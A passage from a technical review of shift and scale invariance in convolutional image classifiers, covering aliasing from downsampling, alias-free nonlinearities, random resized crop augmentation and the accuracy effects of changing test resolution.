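|---|---|---|---|
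| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| After the ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

The coarse grid lands on the peak of the blurred point in one case and on either side of it in the other. Both sets of samples sum to 8, but only one contains a value above the threshold. (The published table has a 6 where this one has a 1, as if the unit passed on values above its threshold unchanged. The conclusion is the same.)

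A better blur doesn't solve this. Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the rest intact. If the peak falls on a grid point, that sample is 1 and the others are 0. If it falls midway between two grid points, those two samples are about 0.64, with smaller positive and negative values farther out. The samples add up to 1 in both cases, but a ReLU with a threshold of 0.8 outputs 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Interpolating between the samples would recover the missing peak, but the ReLU acts on each sample separately.

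Whether this happens depends on the network's learned weights and biases, so adding a blur cannot guarantee invariance. The unblurred first stride may also account for some of the remaining instability in ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, but the retest does not separate the two causes.

### Where the blur helps accuracy

Reduced aliasing may not be the only cause of the gain in accuracy, because a blur also widens the receptive field, smooths the nonlinearity's output and affects how training adjusts the weights. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* by adding blurs to different parts of ResNet-50.

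They first asked which layers could learn to blur by themselves. A filter several pixels wide can learn to average neighbouring values, but a one-pixel filter can only multiply each value by a constant. ResNet has one-pixel filters in its *skip connections*, which carry a feature map past a group of layers and add it back afterwards. When the group downsamples, the skip connection must too, and it uses a one-pixel filter with a stride of two, so everything above the Nyquist limit aliases.

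The results match this reasoning. The unmodified network reached 76.49% accuracy on ImageNet. A three-by-three blur in the strided skip connections alone raised this to 77.15%. The same blur on the first layer, whose seven-by-seven filters can already learn to smooth, lowered it to 76.10%. Blurring everywhere was far worse, reducing accuracy to about 61% with the widest filters. The best version, which blurred at every strided layer except the first convolution, reached 77.47%. If the main benefit were a wider receptive field or smoother training, it would be hard to explain why the blur's location mattered so much.

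Vasconcelos and colleagues also differ from Zhang in blurring before the ReLU rather than after it. This order preserves the sharp detail that the ReLU creates, which they regard as harmless until the next downsampling step. They may be right about accuracy, which they set out to improve, but the detail can harm shift invariance sooner. In the bright-point example, which blurs, samples and then applies the ReLU, the pooled sum depends on position as soon as the ReLU has acted.

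In these experiments, training on more varied images was not a substitute for blurring. Vasconcelos and colleagues trained four networks for longer, with and without blurring and with and without RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training photographs. The plain network reached 77.36% accuracy, the augmented one 77.32%, the blurred one 77.76%, and the one with both 78.45%. They then removed each of sixteen bands of spatial frequencies in turn from the test images. Augmentation helped when the lowest frequencies were missing and hurt when any other band was, whereas the blurred network did better than the plain one in every case.

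ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, including pixelation, which removes detail by imitating a small image enlarged into visible blocks. On a scale where an older network, AlexNet, has an error of 100, a published ResNet-50 had an error of 77 on pixelated images. Zhang's version had an error of 71, but the version by Vasconcelos and colleagues had an error of 81, even though its average over all fifteen kinds of damage was better than Zhang's. The comparison is rough because the networks come from different training runs, but it does not support the idea that less aliasing reliably helps with low-resolution images.

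### Choosing the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, obtained exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts without blurring. With a stride of two, a one-dimensional map can be sampled at either its even or its odd positions. A one-pixel shift moves the values from one set of positions to the other, but an ordinary network always keeps the even positions.

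*Adaptive polyphase sampling* keeps the grid whose values have the largest sum of squares. In the max-pooling example, the map 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 contains 0 1 0 1 on one grid, with a sum of squares of 2, and 1 1 1 1 on the other, with a sum of 4. Shifting the map by one position swaps the two sets, but the rule still picks 1 1 1 1. An image has four grids instead of two, and all the feature maps in a layer use the same one.

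The network keeps the same values when the image shifts, although their arrangement may shift, so a ReLU treats them identically and the bright-point problem never arises. The network is invariant even before training and on images unlike any it has seen. Chaman and Dokmanić showed this by turning CIFAR-10 images upside down. A ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling gave shifted versions of an image the same class 100% of the time, compared with 89% for one with the Bin-5 blur and 85% for one trained on shifted images. However, all three classified fewer than half of the upside-down images correctly.

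On ImageNet, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Blurring alone, with the Bin-5 filter, reached 87.9% consistency. When Chaman and Dokmanić combined adaptive sampling with blurring, consistency was slightly below 100% because two grids had exactly equal sums of squares for a few of the 50,000 images.

These figures are for circular shifts and convolutions, which wrap around at the edges of the image. A real camera movement brings new content into the frame. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops on CIFAR-10, the consistency of four networks with adaptive sampling fell to between 92.5% and 95.2%, compared with between 88.9% and 91.4% without it.

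The guarantee doesn't extend to enlargement. A whole-pixel shift moves existing values between the grids, but enlarging an image creates new values by interpolation, so no choice of grid gives the same samples as the original.

### Nonlinearities that do not alias

When an image grows slightly, a part of an object usually moves by a fraction of a pixel, so invariance to fractional shifts is closer to what rescaling requires. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) built a network with this property. They treated each feature map as samples of a continuous signal and required every layer to act as it would on that signal, so that no result depends on where the samples fall.

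ReLU cannot meet this requirement. Its sharp corner creates frequencies with no upper limit, so no grid is fine enough to represent them all. A polynomial creates new frequencies only up to a limit. For example, squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency.

The ideally blurred point from the earlier example had samples of 1 and zeros on one grid, and 0.64, 0.64 and smaller values on the other. Squaring them gives a total of exactly 1 on both grids, where the ReLU gave 0.2 and 0. Cubing them gives 1 on one grid and 0.5 on the other, because a cube creates higher frequencies than a square. The result for the cube contradicts a theorem stated by Chaman and Dokmanić, that every whole-number power keeps the two totals equal.

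Even squaring a feature map requires a finer grid to keep the whole map, and not just its sum, free of aliasing. Michaeli and colleagues therefore interpolate the map onto a finer grid, apply the polynomial there, remove the excess frequencies with an ideal low-pass filter, and return to the original grid. For a polynomial of degree d, the grid must be at least (d + 1)/2 times finer, which is 1.5 times for a square. Some of the new frequencies still alias on that grid, but only into the range that the filter removes.

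They applied these changes one after another to ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and trained each version on ImageNet. The two right-hand columns give the share of photographs that kept their predicted class after a circular shift.

| Version, each including the changes above it | Top-1 accuracy | Whole-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
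| Polynomial of degree 2 | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal blur before downsampling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra nonlinearity before the first blur | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Alias-free normalisation | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Finer grid for the polynomial | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |

The blur initially lowered accuracy by 2.8 points because ConvNeXt has no nonlinearity before its first downsampling layer. Two linear filters give the same result in either order, so blurring at that point is equivalent to blurring the input photograph. Adding a nonlinearity before the blur recovered most of the lost accuracy.

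The last row supports Azulay and Weiss's diagnosis. With an ideal blur at every downsampling step, about 3% of predictions still changed. Applying the nonlinearity on a finer grid reduced that to zero.

With adaptive sampling, the same ConvNeXt kept 99.998% of its predictions under whole-pixel shifts but only 93.2% under half-pixel shifts, barely more than the unmodified network. Michaeli and colleagues also measured the share of photographs that each network classified correctly at every fractional shift tested. This share was 76.3% with adaptive sampling, 77.8% for the unmodified network, and 81.0% for the alias-free network, the same as its ordinary accuracy.

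Training this network took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39, though faster code might narrow the gap. The guarantee again covers only circular shifts and assumes ideal interpolation between pixels, but most software resizes images with cruder methods. When Michaeli and colleagues shifted images with bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of the nearest pixels, the network was no longer perfectly stable, but it still did better than the other two.

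### Aliasing in normalisation layers

The table also includes a change to *normalisation*, the step that keeps a network's values in a convenient range by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2025) shows when this step is compatible with shifts. Subtracting the mean always is, but dividing by the standard deviation is compatible only if the standard deviation is the same at every position.

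ConvNeXt's normalisation layer computes a separate standard deviation at every position, across all the feature maps. Dividing by it multiplies each map by a signal that varies over the image, and the product of two varying signals contains higher frequencies than either. The layer is therefore equivariant to whole-pixel shifts but not to fractional ones. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in ResNets, divides a whole feature map by a single number and is equivariant to both. The replacement layer that Michaeli and colleagues designed is also equivariant to both.

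Scanvic and colleagues compared shifting feature maps from a ResNet-18 before normalisation with shifting them after it, using an error measure that is zero when the two results agree. For fractional shifts, the error was about 0.0024 for ConvNeXt's normalisation and about 0.000001 for batch normalisation. A third type, which learns a separate multiplier for each position, had an error of 0.5 even for whole-pixel shifts.

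In ConvNeXt, normalisation causes little error compared with the nonlinearities. When Michaeli and colleagues replaced the normalisation, consistency under half-pixel shifts did not improve, and accuracy fell by 0.85 points. They needed the replacement to guarantee exact consistency. Normalisation also cannot explain ResNet-50's instability, because batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, doesn't alias.

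Another approach is to constrain the filters themselves. Chaman and Dokmanić describe a 2019 method by Sundaramoorthi and Wang that builds each filter from Gauss–Hermite functions, which are bell curves multiplied by polynomials. Because these functions are smooth, the classifier is less sensitive to shifts, though not exactly invariant to them.

### The filters keep their size

Azulay and Weiss's CIFAR-10 network without strides avoids all aliasing from downsampling, but this approach requires steeply more computation in deeper layers. Zhang estimates that removing the strides from his VGG network, and spacing the filter weights farther apart to compensate, would multiply the computation by 4 in the second block of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

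Full invariance to shifts does not make a network scale invariant. A network without strides gives the same output wherever a shrunken picture appears, but its design does not ensure the same output at two different sizes. The filter (−1, 2, −1) had a stride of one and still missed the wider bars.

An alias-free nonlinearity doesn't make a network scale invariant either. The formula for enlargement requires a filter of a different width even for continuous images, which have no aliasing. Michaeli and colleagues' network behaves as though its feature maps were continuous, so the formula applies to it.

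Reducing aliasing should make a classifier's scores change more smoothly as an image is rescaled. Zhang's lower flip rates are consistent with this, since the scaling sequences in ImageNet-P proceed in small steps. But removing aliasing doesn't change the size of the filters, so it cannot by itself keep the scores constant. An ordinary network has to learn any further tolerance of size from its training images.

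## What random cropping and resizing during training teach

Random resized crops show a network each photograph at many magnifications, so it might learn scale invariance from training even though its architecture lacks it. It could do so by learning more features that each respond to one size, or by learning filters that respond alike at several sizes. *Learning scale-variant and scale-invariant features for deep image classification* (2016) expected training on randomly resized images to produce the first kind, and perhaps also the second.

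Random cropping can make an object larger than it appears when the whole photograph fills the input, but never smaller. By default, each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area, so an object can take up as much as 12.5 times more of the input's area than it otherwise would, making it about 3.5 times as wide. If a class contains only close-ups, cropping can only enlarge the objects further.

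### The photographer's bias

Azulay and Weiss examined how large objects are in the original ImageNet photographs. They marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the photographs of one class, the Tibetan terrier. The position of the eyes shows where the face is in the frame, and the distance between them roughly measures the face's size. Almost every photograph was a close-up with the face in the centre.

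They then applied a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ from an expected pattern by more than chance, to all the ImageNet categories. They concluded that the collection is extremely biased in the positions and sizes of objects, which they call the photographer's bias. The test is better evidence that the bias exists than of how strong it is, because with enough photographs even a slight bias is statistically significant.

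If the training photos of terriers show large, centred faces, a network can reach zero training error on them by learning to tolerate shifts of those faces. Tolerating shifts of a small dog at the edge of a field would not lower that error further. Whether the network tolerates them anyway depends on how well what it learned generalizes to images unlike the training photos.

### Typical and unusual photographs

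To test this, Azulay and Weiss needed a measure of how familiar a photograph is. They took the features φ(x) that ResNet50 passes to its final layer for a photograph x, and compared them with the features of every training photograph. The typicality of x is the average over its ten closest matches x₁ to x₁₀,

t(x) = (1/10) Σ ρ(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)),

where ρ is the normalised correlation, which is high when two sets of features have the same pattern regardless of their overall strength. A close-up of a dog's face has many near matches and scores high. The same dog photographed from a distance, among several other objects, scores low.

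They computed this score for 1,000 random validation photographs and applied the crop protocol's one-pixel shift. The predicted class almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but the probability of a change approached 0.3 for the least typical ones, even though the crops were of the same kind as in training. Three networks with different architectures had similar rates at each level of typicality, which fits the idea that the shared training photographs limited what the networks learned.

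However, the typicality score depends on more than size. The distant dog is small, but it is also surrounded by clutter, and an odd pose or a rare background would lower the score too. A photograph may also score low because ResNet50 represents it poorly. The experiment is good evidence that learned tolerance of shifts is limited to familiar pictures, but weaker evidence that an unusual size makes a picture unfamiliar.

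### Three training regimes on CIFAR-10

If the problem is a lack of variety in the training images, adding variety should fix it, as Engstrom and colleagues proposed in 2017. Adding shrunken photographs surrounded by black to the training set made their networks more stable on such pictures.

Azulay and Weiss asked whether a network trained this way learns to ignore shifts in general. They trained one ResNet50 on the small images of CIFAR-10 unchanged, another on images shrunk by random amounts and placed at random positions on a black background, and a third on images enlarged and cropped at random. They then had all three classify pictures of various sizes before and after a one-pixel shift.

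Stability improved mainly for pictures made in the same way as the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss saw no evidence that a network learned from these examples the general tolerance of shifts that their network without strides had. They again measured one-pixel shifts at different sizes, so their results don't show how consistently a network trained on many sizes classifies a picture when its size changes.

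### Shifts and sizes in the standard crop

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) separated the effects of position and size in the random resized crop. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different cropping methods and tested every version on ordinary central crops.

| Training images | Position varies | Size varies | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
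| Central crop of fixed size | no | no | 63.49% |
| Central crop of random size | no | yes | 67.84% |
| Fixed-size crop at a random position | yes | no | 67.93% |
| Random shift of up to 30% | yes | no | 69.14% |
| The same shift, then a central crop of random size | yes | yes | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | yes | yes | 70.05% |

Varying the size added 4.4 points when nothing else varied, but only about 0.2 points when the network also trained on shifted photographs. Most of the benefit of the standard crop therefore seems to come from shifts, perhaps partly because downsampling leaves the network sensitive to them.

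Bouchacourt and colleagues also compared features directly, because accuracy on ordinary photographs does not measure invariance. Their score is (b − d)/b, where d is the distance between the features of a photograph and those of its enlarged copy, and b is the distance when the enlarged copy comes from a different, randomly chosen photograph. The score is 1 if enlargement leaves the features unchanged, and 0 if a photograph's features are as far from those of its own enlarged copy as from those of an unrelated one.

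Bouchacourt and colleagues found that standard augmentation "barely increases scale invariance". Training raised the average score for shifts, but the score for enlargement stayed the same as in an untrained network. They tested enlargement but not shrinking, and random crops already train the network on enlarged objects, so unfamiliar sizes are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. The features could still change in ways that the final layer ignores, in which case the predicted class would be steadier than the score indicates.

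More variation in size does not always improve accuracy. When Bouchacourt and colleagues drew mostly small crops, covering about 16% of the photograph on average, accuracy fell to 63.74%, almost the same as with no augmentation. One reason is that objects then look much larger in training than in testing. The best setting also depends on how long the network trains. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026), the smallest crops largely determined the strength of the augmentation, and longer training required stronger augmentation. A single comparison at one training length therefore can't establish how much a network gains from varied sizes.

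Networks trained with augmentation retain information about size. *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?* (2020) tested whether the values inside a trained network reveal which changes an image has undergone, including changes of scale. They do for many kinds of change, usually most clearly in the early layers. Such training therefore does not make every layer invariant to size, though the output could still be invariant if later layers discard the information.

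### Faces shown at one size

Srivastava and Grill-Spector (2018), in *The Effect of Learning Strategy versus Inherent Architecture Properties*, tested whether tolerance learned on ImageNet carries over to new objects. They photographed 101 people from 15 angles each against a grey background and trained networks to identify them. Every training face was centred and the same size. The test faces were 0.582, 0.763, 1, 1.31, 1.717 or 2.25 times that size.

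The experiment covered AlexNet, SqueezeNet, two VGG networks and two ResNets, each trained in three ways. Some networks started from weights learned on ImageNet and adjusted all of them to the faces. Others kept the ImageNet weights fixed and learned only a new final layer. The rest learned everything from the faces alone. (A seventh network, an AlexNet with an added module for transforming its input, trained only on the faces.)

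Pretraining on ImageNet helped considerably with shifted faces. Networks whose pretrained weights were fine-tuned did best, and those with no pretraining did worst. Pretraining made little difference for resized faces. With or without it, accuracy fell as the faces' size moved away from the training size, and no architecture was consistently better than the rest.

ImageNet's bias cannot fully explain this contrast, because its objects have typical positions as well as typical sizes. The contrast may also come from the architecture, which shares filters across positions, so a feature learned from ImageNet is available wherever a face appears. Recognising a new face at twice the size takes filters suited to the larger face, and the network has no examples of the face at that size from which to learn to use them. Even when the earlier layers stay fixed, the final layer has the same difficulty,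 because it learned the faces from features produced at one size.

Shrinking a face reduced accuracy more than enlarging it by the same factor. Srivastava and Grill-Spector suspect that lost detail is the cause, and a separate test gives this some support. When they removed detail without changing the final size, by shrinking the faces and enlarging them again, the pretrained networks did clearly worse than those trained from scratch. Pretraining may have made the networks rely more on fine detail, which would offset some of its benefit for small faces. This would not explain why pretraining helped little with enlarged faces.

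*S2P-Net* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. A convolutional network trained without changes of size classified 99.8% of objects correctly at the training size but only 20.8% at 0.6 times that size. Guessing among the four classes would give about 25% if they were equally common.

In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) also found no clear difference between architectures. The study shrank the input of 20 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and recorded the smallest relative scale S at which each kept a fixed share of its original accuracy A. The best-fitting line was S = 1.639 − 1.282A, so a network with 70% accuracy would keep that share down to about 0.74 of the original scale, and one with 80% down to about 0.61. Accuracy accounted for 79% of the variation in S, and adding the type of architecture did not improve the fit significantly. Twenty networks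 in seven families are too few to exclude moderate differences between families, and the correlation doesn't show whether better training, more varied augmentation or something else explains both accuracy and tolerance to shrinking.

### Training on a wide range of sizes

Srivastava and Grill-Spector also tried training on two positions and sizes instead of one. Without pretraining, the networks still tolerated changes in position and size poorly. But two sizes are a small sample, and a fairer test would cover a continuous range.

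*Graded convolutional networks* (Shaska, 2026) compares two ordinary convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. One was trained on digits of a single size, and the other on digits scaled by random factors between 0.5 and 2, with five times as many passes through the data.

| Training sizes | Accuracy at half size | At original size | At double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One size | 36.9% | 94.9% | 33.1% |
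| 0.5 to 2 times the original | 75.4% | 92.8% | 86.1% |

Augmentation recovered most of the lost accuracy at both ends of this fourfold range. Accuracy still varied with size, even though the test sizes lay within the training range. A network that Shaska designed to handle scale reached 95.5% at half size after training on one size, so lost detail cannot explain most of the ordinary network's shortfall there. Each figure for the ordinary network comes from a single run, but gaps of 17 and 7 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

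The results in *SEIS* (2026) are more favourable to augmentation. A ResNet-18 trained with affine changes, which include shifts, rotations and rescalings, kept more equivariance in its deeper layers than one trained without them. The test used the same family of changes as the training, so it shows only what a network learns within its training range.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) comes closest to contradicting Azulay and Weiss. Two-layer networks trained on augmented handwritten digits learned an invariance that hardly weakened on a completely different dataset. This is evidence that invariance can carry over to unfamiliar images, at least in very small networks. But the test kept the same range of transformations, so it doesn't show whether the invariance extends to objects larger or smaller than any in training.

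*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* found that augmentation can make an ordinary network as data-efficient as an equivariant one if training lasts long enough. However, it tested transformers that modelled interactions between rigid bodies, not networks that handle objects of different sizes in images. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks on labelling every pixel of images whose objects had been rescaled separately, and found augmentation effective but "far from optimal".

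These findings conflict less than they seem to. Augmentation improves behaviour at the sizes it includes, sometimes greatly, but the favourable results do not show that it works at other sizes. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, consider it unclear how well augmentation would work over wide ranges of scale. They also argue that a vision system should not have to see a new object from every distance at which it will later need to recognise it. Augmentation can supply artificial views at other sizes, but someone has to choose the range of sizes in advance.

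### Whether invariance costs accuracy

Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteeing invariance for every input may lower accuracy on datasets with a strong photographer's bias. If terriers nearly always appear in close-up and another animal nearly always appears at a distance, apparent size helps to tell them apart. A fully scale-invariant network could not use apparent size, so it would lose accuracy on test photographs with the same bias, although it might do better on photographs taken in other ways.

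Azulay and Weiss did not test the warning, and the evidence since then is indirect. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet classes had lower accuracy with random resized crops than without augmentation, by as much as 22 points. The change in size may not be the cause, because the crops also shift objects and cut parts of them away, and the researchers found no clear pattern among the affected classes. In Shaska's experiment, training on many sizes lowered accuracy at the original size by 2.1 points.

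Both results concern invariance encouraged by augmentation, but the warning is about invariance guaranteed by design, which can have the opposite effect. In *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), training on rotated images lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by an average of 7.71 points over nine datasets. A version with built-in rotation invariance was 13 points more accurate than the augmented network, and so about 5 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 also became more accurate on ImageNet when they made it exactly invariant to circular shifts, despite the bias towards centred objects.

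Size may still be a more useful clue than position or orientation, because it often depends on what an object is as well as its distance from the camera. The warning is plausible for a network that discards size entirely, but it applies less to a scale-equivariant network, which keeps size information that its final layer can use.

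## A network trained at 224 pixels and tested at other resolutions

Random resized crops enlarge objects during training, but the central crops used in testing do not. Objects therefore tend to be smaller in testing than in training, even when both inputs are 224 pixels wide. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) measured how this mismatch affects accuracy and found that a network trained at 224 pixels is most accurate when tested at a higher resolution, about 288 pixels.

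### Accuracy at eight test sizes

Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random resized crops 224 pixels wide, then tested it at eight sizes without changing any weights. This changes the resolution rather than rescaling the object. A ResNet's final feature map is 1/32 as wide as its input. The network accepts inputs of different sizes because global average pooling reduces each feature to one number, whatever the map's width.

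| Test size in pixels | Final feature map | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 × 2 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 4 × 4 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 7 × 7 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 8 × 8 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 9 × 9 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 10 × 10 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 12 × 12 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 14 × 14 | 76.6% |

Accuracy is 1.4 points higher at 288 pixels than at the training size of 224. Doubling the input's width to 448 pixels lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, whereas reducing it to 128 lowers it by 11.6. It is puzzling that accuracy doesn't peak at the training size, since training fits the filters and the final layer to inputs of that size.

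### Why objects look larger in training

Touvron and colleagues start from a simple camera model. A flat square object of side R faces the camera at a distance Z. Its image has a side of

r = fR/Z

pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For a photograph of H by W pixels, f = k√(HW), where 1/k = 2 tan(θ/2) and θ is the camera's angle of view. This angle is between 40 and 60 degrees for most cameras, so k is between about 0.9 and 1.4. Writing r₁ for R/Z gives r = k√(HW) r₁.

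In training, the random resized crop selects a region that covers a share σ² of the photograph's area. If the photograph and the region are both square, the region is σ times as wide as the photograph. Resizing it to K_train pixels multiplies every length by K_train/(σ√(HW)), so the apparent object size becomes

r_train = k K_train r₁/σ.

(The paper's formula for the sides of the region contains σ where this result requires σ², which appears to be a misprint.)

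In testing, the whole photograph is K_image pixels wide after resizing, which gives

r_test = k K_image r₁.

Keeping only the central square doesn't change the size of anything inside it. Dividing the two results gives

r_test/r_train = σ K_image/K_train.

The camera, the object's distance and the photograph's original resolution all cancel out, so the ratio does not depend on the details of the camera model.

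Suppose a dog takes up a quarter of the width of a square photograph. The usual test procedure resizes the photograph to 256 pixels before keeping the central 224, so the dog is 64 pixels wide. In training, it is 56 pixels wide if the crop covers the whole photograph, 112 if σ is 0.5, and 200 if σ is 0.28, its minimum.

The average ratio follows from the way the crop chooses its region. It draws σ² uniformly between 0.08 and 1, so σ has the density 2σ/(σ₊² − σ₋²) between σ₋ = 0.28 and σ₊ = 1. Its mean is

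E[σ] = (2/3)(σ₊³ − σ₋³)/(σ₊² − σ₋²)
= (2/3)(1 − 0.022)/(1 − 0.078)
≈ 0.71.

Multiplying by 256/224 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues report as about 0.80. On this measure, an object in testing is about four fifths of its training size. Enlarging the test image by a factor of 1.25, to 280 pixels, would remove the mismatch, and this is close to the 288 pixels that worked best.

The close agreement depends partly on the choice of average. Dividing the test size by the average training size, instead of averaging the ratio, gives about 0.73 and a predicted test size of 306 pixels. Accuracy barely changes between test sizes of 288 and 320 pixels, so the measurements fit both predictions.

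Touvron and colleagues enlarged the resized test photograph and the central square together, because zooming in on the centre would also enlarge the objects but cut away more of the scene.

### Training without random resizing

If random resized crops cause the mismatch, training without them should reduce the benefit of larger test images. Touvron and colleagues tested this by training a second ResNet-50 on fixed-size crops taken from random positions.

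| Test size | Random resized crops | Fixed-size crops |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| 256 | 78.0% | 75.2% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 71.7% |

The largest gain from increasing the test size fell from 1.4 points to 0.6. For networks trained at 128 pixels, it fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Fixed-size crops don't systematically enlarge objects in training, so the remaining gain needs another explanation, likely that larger test images contain more detail.

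The table also shows which size changes a network learns to tolerate from random crops. From 224 to 384 pixels, the network trained with fixed-size crops lost 2.9 points of accuracy, while the one trained with random crops gained 0.7. Below 224 pixels, the two networks lost accuracy at almost the same rate, which makes sense because random crops never shrink an object.

Networks trained at other resolutions also did best on test images larger than their training images. The best of the tested sizes was 128 pixels for a network trained at 64, 224 for networks trained at 128 or 160, and 448 for one trained at 384. The formula predicts the same proportional increase at every resolution, but the observed increase was 100% for the smallest training size and 17% for the largest. The tested sizes were too far apart to locate each peak precisely, but the trend would fit with extra detail helping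 small images most.

### Fewer positions to average

Changing the resolution also changes the values that reach the final layer. Global average pooling combines 49 values per feature at 224 pixels but only 4 at 64 pixels. None of these values is negative after the ReLU, so their average is zero only when the feature is absent at every position, which is more likely with 4 positions than with 49.

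Touvron and colleagues found that the share of pooled values equal to zero rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. Both rose because each pooled value is an average of 49 numbers at 224 pixels but only four at 64, and an average of fewer numbers varies more. At 448 pixels, where each average covers 196 numbers, the pooled values had fewer zeros and less spread than at 224. The final layer learned its weights from 7 by 7 maps, so at other resolutions it receives values outside the range it was fitted to.

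This effect depends on the filters' fixed size. At 448 pixels, each of the 196 positions in an ordinary network responds to a smaller part of the scene than a position does at 224 pixels. If the network were scale-equivariant, the averages would barely change with resolution.

Touvron and colleagues tried to correct the statistics without retraining. In one attempt, they fitted a two-parameter curve, the Fréchet distribution, to the pooled values at each resolution and rescaled the values to match those at 224 pixels. The curve fitted almost perfectly, but accuracy did not improve. In another, they matched the values before the last ReLU to their training distribution. Accuracy at 64 pixels rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%, and at 384 pixels it fell from 77.7% to 76.8%. Restoring the usual range of values is not enough, presumably because the filters respond to different parts of the image at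 a new resolution.

### Fine-tuning the last layers

Fine-tuning the end of the network at the test resolution was the remedy that worked. Touvron and colleagues trained the final linear layer and the last batch normalisation for another 60 passes through the training photographs, this time resized and cropped as in testing, and left all earlier filters unchanged. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so it can adjust how often the following ReLU outputs zero.

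| Layers fine-tuned | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Final linear layer | 40.6% | 67.3% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Final linear layer and last batch normalisation | 41.7% | 67.7% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 78.4% |

At 224 pixels, fine-tuning added only 0.1 points, even though the photographs used for it showed objects at their typical test sizes. New weights at the end of the network were evidently not enough to compensate for smaller objects. Enlarging the test images without fine-tuning added 1.4 points. Doing both added 2.0 points and raised the best test size from 288 to 384 pixels. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from the final linear layer, and batch normalisation matters more when the training and test resolutions are far apart.

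A network trained at 128 pixels and fine-tuned for 224 reached 77.1% accuracy in 124 hours of computation, compared with 77.0% in 134 hours for the network trained at 224. The difference in computing time was larger at 384 pixels. Training at 224 and fine-tuning for 384 took 152 hours in total and gave 79.0% at 384 pixels, while training at 384 from the start took 349 hours and gave 78.2%.

The best ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on ImageNet alone reached 79.8% accuracy. That network was also trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, and CutMix alone gives 78.4% at 224 pixels. With ordinary training, fine-tuning reached 79.0% to 79.1%.

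Fine-tuning recovered much less of the accuracy lost on small inputs. A ResNet-50 trained at 64 pixels classified 63.2% of photographs correctly at that size, so the network trained at 224 does not fall to 29.4% only because the images lack detail. We can divide the total loss of 47.6 points into three parts:

- Fine-tuning the last layers recovers 12.3 points.
- Training the whole network at 64 pixels recovers another 21.5 points.
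- The remaining 13.8 points separate the network trained at 64 pixels from the one trained at 224, each tested at its own training size.

The 21.5 points must come from retraining the earlier layers, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged. They roughly measure how poorly filters learned at 224 pixels suit an image less than a third as wide. The last 13.8 points probably overstate how much accuracy is lost because of missing detail, since objects also appeared larger in training than in testing for the network trained at 64 pixels.

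### Zeros around the border

Changing the resolution also affects the borders of the feature maps. Before applying a three-by-three filter, a network usually surrounds the map with zeros so that the output stays the same size. These zeros make up a larger share of a small map than of a large one.

Networks can come to depend on this zero padding. *Partial Convolution based Padding* (2018) trained a ResNet-50 with zero padding, then tested it with partial convolution padding, which treats the pixels beyond the border as missing and rescales the filter's output to compensate. Accuracy dropped by 16.4%, compared with only 0.7% when a network trained with partial convolution padding was tested with zero padding.

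The exact width of the input also matters. In a ResNet with a 224-pixel-wide input, filters with a stride of two use the padding zeros on the left and top of a map but skip those on the right and bottom. If the width is 225 pixels, or any other number one more than a multiple of 32, the filters use the zeros on opposite sides equally. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, retrained five networks after adding one row and one column of constant value to each image. Although this added no information, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%, and the other four networks also improved.

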